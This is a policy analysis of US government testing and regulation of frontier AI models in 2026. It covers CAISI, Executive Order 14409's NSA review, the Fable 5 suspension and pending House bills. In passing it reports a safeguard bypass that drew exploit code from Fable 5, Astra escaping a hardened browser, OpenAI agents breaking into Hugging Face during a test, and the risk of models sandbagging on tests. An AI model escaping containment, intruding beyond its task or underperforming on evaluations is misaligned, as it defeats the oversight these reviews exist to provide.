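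The order to stop publishing was more serious. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 9 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. The officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

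There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. But CAISI could have held back such details and kept publishing reports like the DeepSeek evaluation, which contains scores and methods but no instructions for an attack.

Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, a July article by Johnson, describes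 CAISI's work as one of the White House's key means of judging which models are a step change in capability. Both accounts could be true if CAISI measures the models and other people decide how to respond.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe software.

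CAISI then lost its second director when Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason but promised a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 3 June, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

Despite the ban on publishing, some of CAISI's work still reached the public when it had a foreign government or a private company as its partner. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached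 step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and reported that the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

In a U.S. Senate letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democrats asked the administration which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide on restrictions, and what role CAISI has. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and called for a statutory framework. Ten days later Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the loss of both directors, the missing web page and the halt to publication. Khanna attributed Fall's departure to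 the White House, but Axios's sources said Fall resigned.

Khanna also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a task the AI Action Plan gives it. The DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May already lacked such findings, so the June order can't fully explain their absence. No one is required to answer such a letter. Without a reporting duty, members of Congress have to learn of changes from the newspapers and then ask about them.

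In September President Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its stated job barely changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force reports to the president and the chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

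On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and it does not name the office.

### Independence or influence

Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

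The critics have the better evidence so far. Nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, but the White House's June order did mute the findings. The order's informality makes this worse, because a written order would at least be a document that Congress could request and a court could examine.

The other side is right that the centre had little influence to lose. If Transformer's account of June is accurate, the Commerce Department had good measurements, but people elsewhere made the decision. Testers who brief the White House directly might be harder to ignore. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress controls the centre's regular funding and a president's favour can help only with its budget request. The centre was also never strongly independent. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and no law protects the centre's director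 or its right to publish.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, which is the regular appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided "up to" that amount for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years, from a federal fund for technology projects called the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer's figure is the better measure of what the centre can spend this year, but because it includes loan money, the regular appropriation is a better guide to the funding the centre can count on.

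The same difference explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

### What a statute would change

Two bills would write the centre into law. Neither would oblige a developer to submit a model, going by the published accounts of them.

Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. It would authorise the centre to develop guidance, standards and benchmarks, and would create testbeds run with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also have NIST develop red-teaming capabilities and would make it easier for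 agencies to hire technical experts. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, deals more directly with the centre. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice its regular appropriation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in a broader draft of his, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, the obstacle was a House rule that caps such bills at a level set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

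The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another Commerce office or a separate agency within the department, and whether to give it more powers and money. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State Department instead. They worry that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth may conflict with finding fault in a leading industry's products. But the centre's access depends on companies trusting it, and a move would put that access at risk while testing remains voluntary.

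The reporting in these bills seems to concern the centre's future and surroundings more than its test results. Obernolte's bill includes the relocation study. The Senate bill, according to MeriTalk, requires the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, to review federal regulation that may hinder AI innovation. It also requires audits of temporary fellows. Congress would not learn from any of these how many models the centre had tested or what it had found. Obernolte's bill authorises funding through 2032, according to Roll Call. This is weaker than a sunset clause because Congress often keeps funding offices after their authorisation lapses.

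Transformer expects a statute to insulate the centre from political influence and help it attract staff. A statute would certainly make the centre harder to abolish, because a commerce secretary can rename or reorganise the present one without asking Congress but could not close an office that the law requires. The statute would need more specific wording to protect the centre from the other events of 2026. A president could still remove the director unless the law limited the grounds for removal, and could still tell the staff to stop publishing unless the law required them to publish.

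The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, the day before Budd wrote to the White House. Neither bill has become law. Like S. 2938, both will lapse when this Congress ends unless members attach them to legislation that passes in the next four weeks.

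## The classified framework under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a second federal review of frontier models and gave the review's central decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend sensitive government networks. Developers may decline to take part. But within four weeks of the signing, the government had used means outside the order to take one company's best models offline and to get another company to release its newest model in stages.

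### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains all the provisions on testing. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. The Commerce Department appears only among the officials they must consult, so the department's CAISI has no guaranteed role.

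The departments had to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus, but was no better at hacking than last year's models, would fall outside the scheme.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is not entirely clear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and the order names no other official for either job. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company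 has no right to see its own result.

A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Many accounts, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, shorten this to 30 days before release, but the release to partners comes before the public launch. If a company planned to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March. The order doesn't limit how much later the public launch could be. It also sets no deadline for the earlier step, in which the government decides whether the model is covered.

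Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give organisations that run critical infrastructure a head start on their defences. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, although they would get a tool before their competitors. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this may create a tiered system, with some companies getting the most capable models first.

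Section 3 ends by stating that it may not be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This gives companies only limited protection, because section 5 expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a company whose review had reached day 45 could not sue over the 30-day limit.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

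Anthropic had already tried something like a trusted-partner release. In April 2026 it gave a model called Mythos only to selected organisations, so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to the partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

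The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had described a possible way around the model's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

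This account comes only from Anthropic, since the government did not publish the letter. If it is accurate, the directive took very little away from attackers. A brief suspension might still have been reasonable, because officials who learn of a bypass in a model this good at hacking can't tell at first how far it reaches. A nineteen-day suspension is much harder to justify on the facts Anthropic gives.

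The department probably acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. The department has often used this power for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security considers the breadth of this directive unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

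Testing before release had not protected Anthropic from export controls. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Further cooperation ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. The controls ended on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

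Anthropic reported the end of a compulsory ban and, in the same announcement, promised the government more access under a voluntary scheme. The government would get earlier access to models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff would work alongside the testers, and the company would supply computing power for government research. Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

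### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a directive. On 25 June, thirteen days after the directive to Anthropic, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted the model to go only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

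OpenAI agreed. The preview began the next day with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how tightly officials controlled the list. The Decoder cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) gives the company's account, in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

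By OpenAI's own standard, the model was not in the most dangerous class. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release. The company also objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems.

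CAISI ran more tests, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for a public launch on 9 July. The preview had lasted thirteen days. Order 14409 sets no time limit for this stage between trusted-partner access and public release.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, by 1 August. Three days later the White House briefed a group of companies on it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework, which covers how a company submits a model and what happens next, so keeping the framework private was a separate decision.

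Parts of the framework reached the press within days. According to Fortune (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that the framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), those at the briefing left with basic questions unanswered, including how long a review would take and who would have access to the model.

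If these reports are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models such as Kimi K3, although their release is the hardest to undo. The reason may be practical, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

The preference for launch-ready models creates a different gap, which OpenAI's next model, Astra, illustrates. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed them. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

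A model like that can do damage before its release. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed parts of its development and release while it improved the safeguards. OpenAI's safety rules required the stronger safeguards. A government review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch would come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

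The administration reviewed Astra before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said of the voluntary process that "we of course did it" and called it productive. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies on testing the model. Its long September account of Astra's safety describes many of the company's own tests but does not mention the government's review or findings.

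### Whether a company could refuse

Altman's "of course" could mean that OpenAI wanted the review or that refusing was unthinkable, and there is evidence for both.

Companies had agreed to testing well before the events of June. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic even supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process. Altman told Axios that close engagement with government institutes would become more important as models improve. Taking part may also be good for business. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies could advertise that their models had completed the review.

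The government has several forms of leverage over the same few firms. It can impose export controls by private letter, so a developer that turned down the NSA might need a licence from the Commerce Department a month later. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers saw the June directive as part of a campaign against the company. Three days after signing Order 14409, the president issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying AI systems that the military depends on. De Mooy adds that the government could invoke the Defense Production Act to compel companies to comply.

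Critics therefore argue that the arrangement amounts to licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it to Fortune as "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same argument and stresses that Congress has given the president no explicit authority for it. Ropes & Gray expects a more gradual process, in which most of the industry joins the voluntary scheme, it becomes the standard of care, and companies outside it face informal pressure.

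GPT-5.6 is better evidence here than Astra. OpenAI described the staged release as voluntary, but it had seen its main rival lose its best models two weeks before, and it accepted a restriction that it said it did not want to see repeated. The companies probably want testing, but they seem to have much less choice about the restrictions that follow. The government could make refusal more realistic by promising in writing that declining will not affect export licences or federal contracts, though a company might reasonably wonder whether the government would keep that promise.

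### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark overrates some skills or misses others, nobody outside has the expertise and the access to notice.

Its solution is to use federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work under long-term government contracts. The Defense Department would designate some of them as third-party assessors, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, divides the work similarly. The centres already have secure buildings and relevant staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers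 they would assess.

However, they depend on government money, and several have worked for years with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. The federation counts those relationships as an advantage. They would help the centres start quickly, but a laboratory that relies on Defense Department contracts is poorly placed to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. The proposal would be better at catching honest mistakes than at resisting pressure from above. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

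A related complaint is that developers can't know where the threshold lies. Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public comment process that usually accompanies a federal standard. The order allows a company to ask whether a model under development is covered, but this helps firms already talking to the government more than it helps others. Before the August briefing, Semafor pointed out that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to opt in to a scheme they had not seen.

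### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, or to do badly on it if a high score brought restrictions. A list of the attacks the NSA considers dangerous might also reveal to other countries what the agency can do, or what it can't yet defend against.

A columnist at Semafor goes further and argues that critics misunderstand the scheme's purpose. In the columnist's view, nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about the subject than the government does. The review can instead give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which any government would want to keep private. This is plausible and fits the order, which puts an intelligence agency in the lead. But if the NSA is mainly preparing itself for these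 capabilities, the scheme is less valuable as a safety measure, and customers shouldn't assume that anyone has found a reviewed model safe.

De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects to hiding the existence, length and outcome of the reviews. For decades, export-control rules have set public thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needs a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes similar public thresholds for AI, and would let a company release its model when the review period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

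Her argument is the stronger one. An enemy would learn almost nothing from knowing when the 30-day clock starts or how a company can contest a decision, and the White House has already described the procedure to a group of companies. Publishing the exact threshold is more difficult, because hacking skill, unlike encryption, has no obvious unit of measurement, and a precise description of the tasks would reveal part of the test. The government could still publish the categories of capability that matter.

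The short review window is easier to defend. OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards ready for release on 1 September, 54 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. The 90-day review in the earlier draft of the order would have lasted longer than that. The Congressional Research Service warns that a short review may miss some risks. It also notes that the scheme's reach depends on major developers choosing to join, and that storing sensitive details about models together in federal systems would make them a target.

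### Changes since September

On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the president to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other organisations thanked the administration for its efforts but insisted that the review process be public. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished the next day.

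An order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made the president's switch to the term "super intelligence" official policy. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, so the change of name should not affect which models the NSA can review. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new statutory definition to Congress.

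In the same week, technology executives signed a White House Accord, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as designed, according to Hindustan Times. The accord is also voluntary. On 4 October the president named four leaders for the Super Intelligence Force: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. None of them holds an office that section 3 names. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. This work could easily overlap with the reviews, but the published descriptions of the force's job do not mention the reviews.

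### What lawmakers have asked for

Order 14409 has no expiry date and doesn't require the agencies to report to Congress. They don't have to tell any committee how many models they have reviewed, what they found or which companies declined.

Members have had to write letters instead. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, including Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the standards for judging a model's security risk as opaque. If the committee's senior Democrat had to ask what those standards were, other members probably knew little about them.

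In their letter, the U.S. senators asked for the public process and standards officials use to decide that a model's development, release, export or continued use should be restricted. They allowed for a classified annex to the unclassified answer, a format that would also suit a regular report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who signed the letter, argued that constantly changing White House demands push foreign customers towards Chinese models, according to her office.

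Some Republicans also want to know more. On 5 August Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about models that companies have built but not released. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, which investigators took several days to trace to an OpenAI model. His letter concerns an earlier stage of development than the framework seems to cover.

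De Mooy makes the most specific proposal for reporting. The government would publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and send Congress an unclassified summary. If the agencies repeatedly failed to report, a sunset or reauthorisation trigger would return the question to Congress. A president could write these terms into an executive order, but the same president or a later one could remove them, so a dependable version would need a statute. The five senators also wanted a statute for the review itself.

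## Mandatory review and audit: the proposals in Congress in 2026

Two bills before the House of Representatives would require outside examination of frontier models. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would test each model, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors hired by the developers would do most of the examination, and the commerce secretary could stop a model in an emergency. Unlike S. 2938, both bills would let the government hold back a dangerous model.

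### Thirty days, and perhaps thirty more

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Gottheimer had argued in June that voluntary cooperation was not enough. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* praises Anthropic for working with the government over Mythos, but warns that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

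According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Order 14409 covers only the cyberattack capabilities. The NSA may lack expertise in pathogens, so it would probably have to borrow specialists from other members of the TRAINS group.

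If a developer submits a model on 1 March and the review period starts that day, the NSA has until 31 March to finish its review. It can extend the review once, to 30 April. If it finishes and recommends no changes, the developer may release the model. If it recommends changes, the developer must generally make them before release, so a fix that takes until June delays the release until June. If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, the developer may release the model without waiting for the result.

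This is close to an approval requirement with a time limit, though how close depends on what the NSA may recommend. An extra filter might take a week to build, but a recommendation not to publish the weights would prevent an open-weight release. Published accounts of the bill don't describe any limit on the recommendations or any way to appeal them.

### When the government misses its deadline

Under release by default, a shortage of testing staff leads to unreviewed releases rather than delays for developers. If five developers each submitted four models or major updates a year, and the NSA's team could review only one at a time, taking 30 days over each, it would finish about 12 of the 20 reviews. The other eight models would be released unexamined. Extensions would help if several models arrived in the same month, but they wouldn't increase the number the team could review in a year.

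If release had to wait for the NSA instead, the same shortage of testers would delay eight products, and the companies would press Congress to hire more. The bill's rule gives them little reason to do so. The public bears the risk and may not know that a review has lapsed.

The deadline could also distort the reviews that do take place. An official who has run out of time on day 59 and is still worried about a model can either allow its release or delay it by sending a hurried, vague recommendation, such as "strengthen the cyber safeguards". Many officials would choose the recommendation, and the developer would struggle to prove it had complied. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials to state the finding behind each recommendation and the change that would satisfy it.

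Developers could also stall. If the review period starts at submission, a company gains by sending its documents late or disorganised. Starting the period only when the NSA confirms that it has everything would solve that problem, but officials could then delay a release by never confirming, much as they could under S. 2938, so the confirmation would need its own deadline.

The rule would help honest developers by setting a date after which government inaction could no longer stop a launch. Anthropic had no such date when it lost Fable 5 in June. But 60 days is a long time in this industry, and every substantial modification would require a new review.

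On balance, release by default is a sensible protection against a tester that is underfunded or hostile to a developer, as long as Congress learns when reviews miss their deadlines. Published accounts of the bill mention no duty to report to Congress and no expiry date. A yearly count of missed deadlines would cost almost nothing and would show whether the programme was working at all.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

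The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a much larger discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June 2026, two days after Order 14409. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that also covered workers, cybersecurity and research. Developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and submit to audits by independent verification organisations under the Commerce Department's supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

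The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and this pre-emption drew the most resistance. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it pre-empted so much state law.

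The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the Commerce Department sections and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but still saw flaws in it.

The new bill's pre-emption of state law is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* names laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill would displace, and regrets the loss of the draft's protections for whistleblowers. The bill also drops the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte's separate bill for the centre would authorise a fifth of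 that.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, so a very large developer has all of them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
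| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it; normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

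The yearly auditor checks only whether the company follows its own rules, which might be weak, while the licensed assessor judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough. The assessor sends the report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether that is adequate.

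The bill counts safeguards as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits would easily pass even if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, because the expected harm is $1 billion. As models become more useful, the bill would allow them to be more dangerous. A private firm would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating either.

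A company wouldn't have to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. It could receive a report in January, launch a new model in March and have its next report due in July. Between reports, the assessor would have to monitor the company and report within seven days any new capability that overturns an earlier finding. The under secretary for AI security, a new post in the Commerce Department, could order an extra assessment at any time. Assessors would also cover models that a company uses only internally. An NSA review before release might come too late for these models. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch.

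The July text has a gap in enforcement. A company that misses one of these steps risks a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not penalise a company that replies on time but refuses to change anything. The department could tighten its minimum requirements for all safety frameworks, but that would be a slow way to deal with one company's refusal. Its only quick remedy is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

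The definition of a frontier model could also become too narrow over time. The under secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the definition to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### The emergency order

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, so one served on 1 March would lapse by 15 April. The developer could ask for a hearing by 11 March, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order issued on 10 April would run until 9 July, and the secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

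These limits are useful, but they give a company little help in the first weeks. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, would hear the challenge to the secretary's own order. No court could lift a provisional order unless the company raised a constitutional claim. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, just over an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. The possible ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

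The section is also in effect a response to the kind of action the Commerce Department took against Fable 5. It would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for ending the order, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

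However, this protection depends on the government's reason for acting. A future secretary could send another unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received, cite ordinary export controls and deny that catastrophic risk was a factor. The bill would protect companies better if it covered any restriction placed on a model for safety or national security reasons.

### What Congress would learn, and when the Act would end

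The FRONTIER Act sets three reporting duties. The secretary must report on the use of emergency orders at least every six months, in unclassified form as far as practicable. From 1 January 2028, the under secretary must report yearly on critical safety incidents. The Government Accountability Office must report each year on the market for licensed assessors, including how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

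The incident report would contain only anonymous, combined figures. Members of Congress could learn, for example, that there had been nine incidents, but not that one company had seven of them. No report has to combine the assessors' findings, although companies must publish redacted copies of the assessments, which committee staff could read one by one.

The Act has no expiry date. This matters most for the states, because the ban on state rules would take effect before the federal duties. If a new version with the same timetable became law on 1 July 2027, the ban would start that month, and the department would have until 28 December to write its licensing rules. If it licensed the first available assessor in March 2028, the largest companies would have until March 2029 to retain one. If nobody qualified for a licence, that duty would never begin.

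The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that certified assessors and much of the science they would need do not yet exist, so pre-emption could leave a period with no working state law if it comes before they do. The draft's three-year limit would not have closed this gap, but it would have forced Congress to examine what had taken the place of state law.

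### The November revision

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that answers several of these objections. It would preserve state laws at least as protective as the federal one, so states could keep enforcing stronger rules while the department was finding assessors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), published ten days later, calls this "floor preemption" and notes that the full text had not yet been released.

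*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) also describes changes to the assessments. The assessments would cover developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI over three years, half the July bill's threshold. Assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff. If a company's response to a problem was inadequate and the problem persisted, the Commerce Department could, after a hearing, order the company to act. This would close the July bill's enforcement gap.

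Developers would choose their own assessors at first. Once there were enough licensed assessors for a category of risk, the department would assign them. Assignment by the department is probably the most valuable change, because an assessor would no longer have to please a company to get its business. But there may not be enough assessors for years.

### Government testers or private assessors

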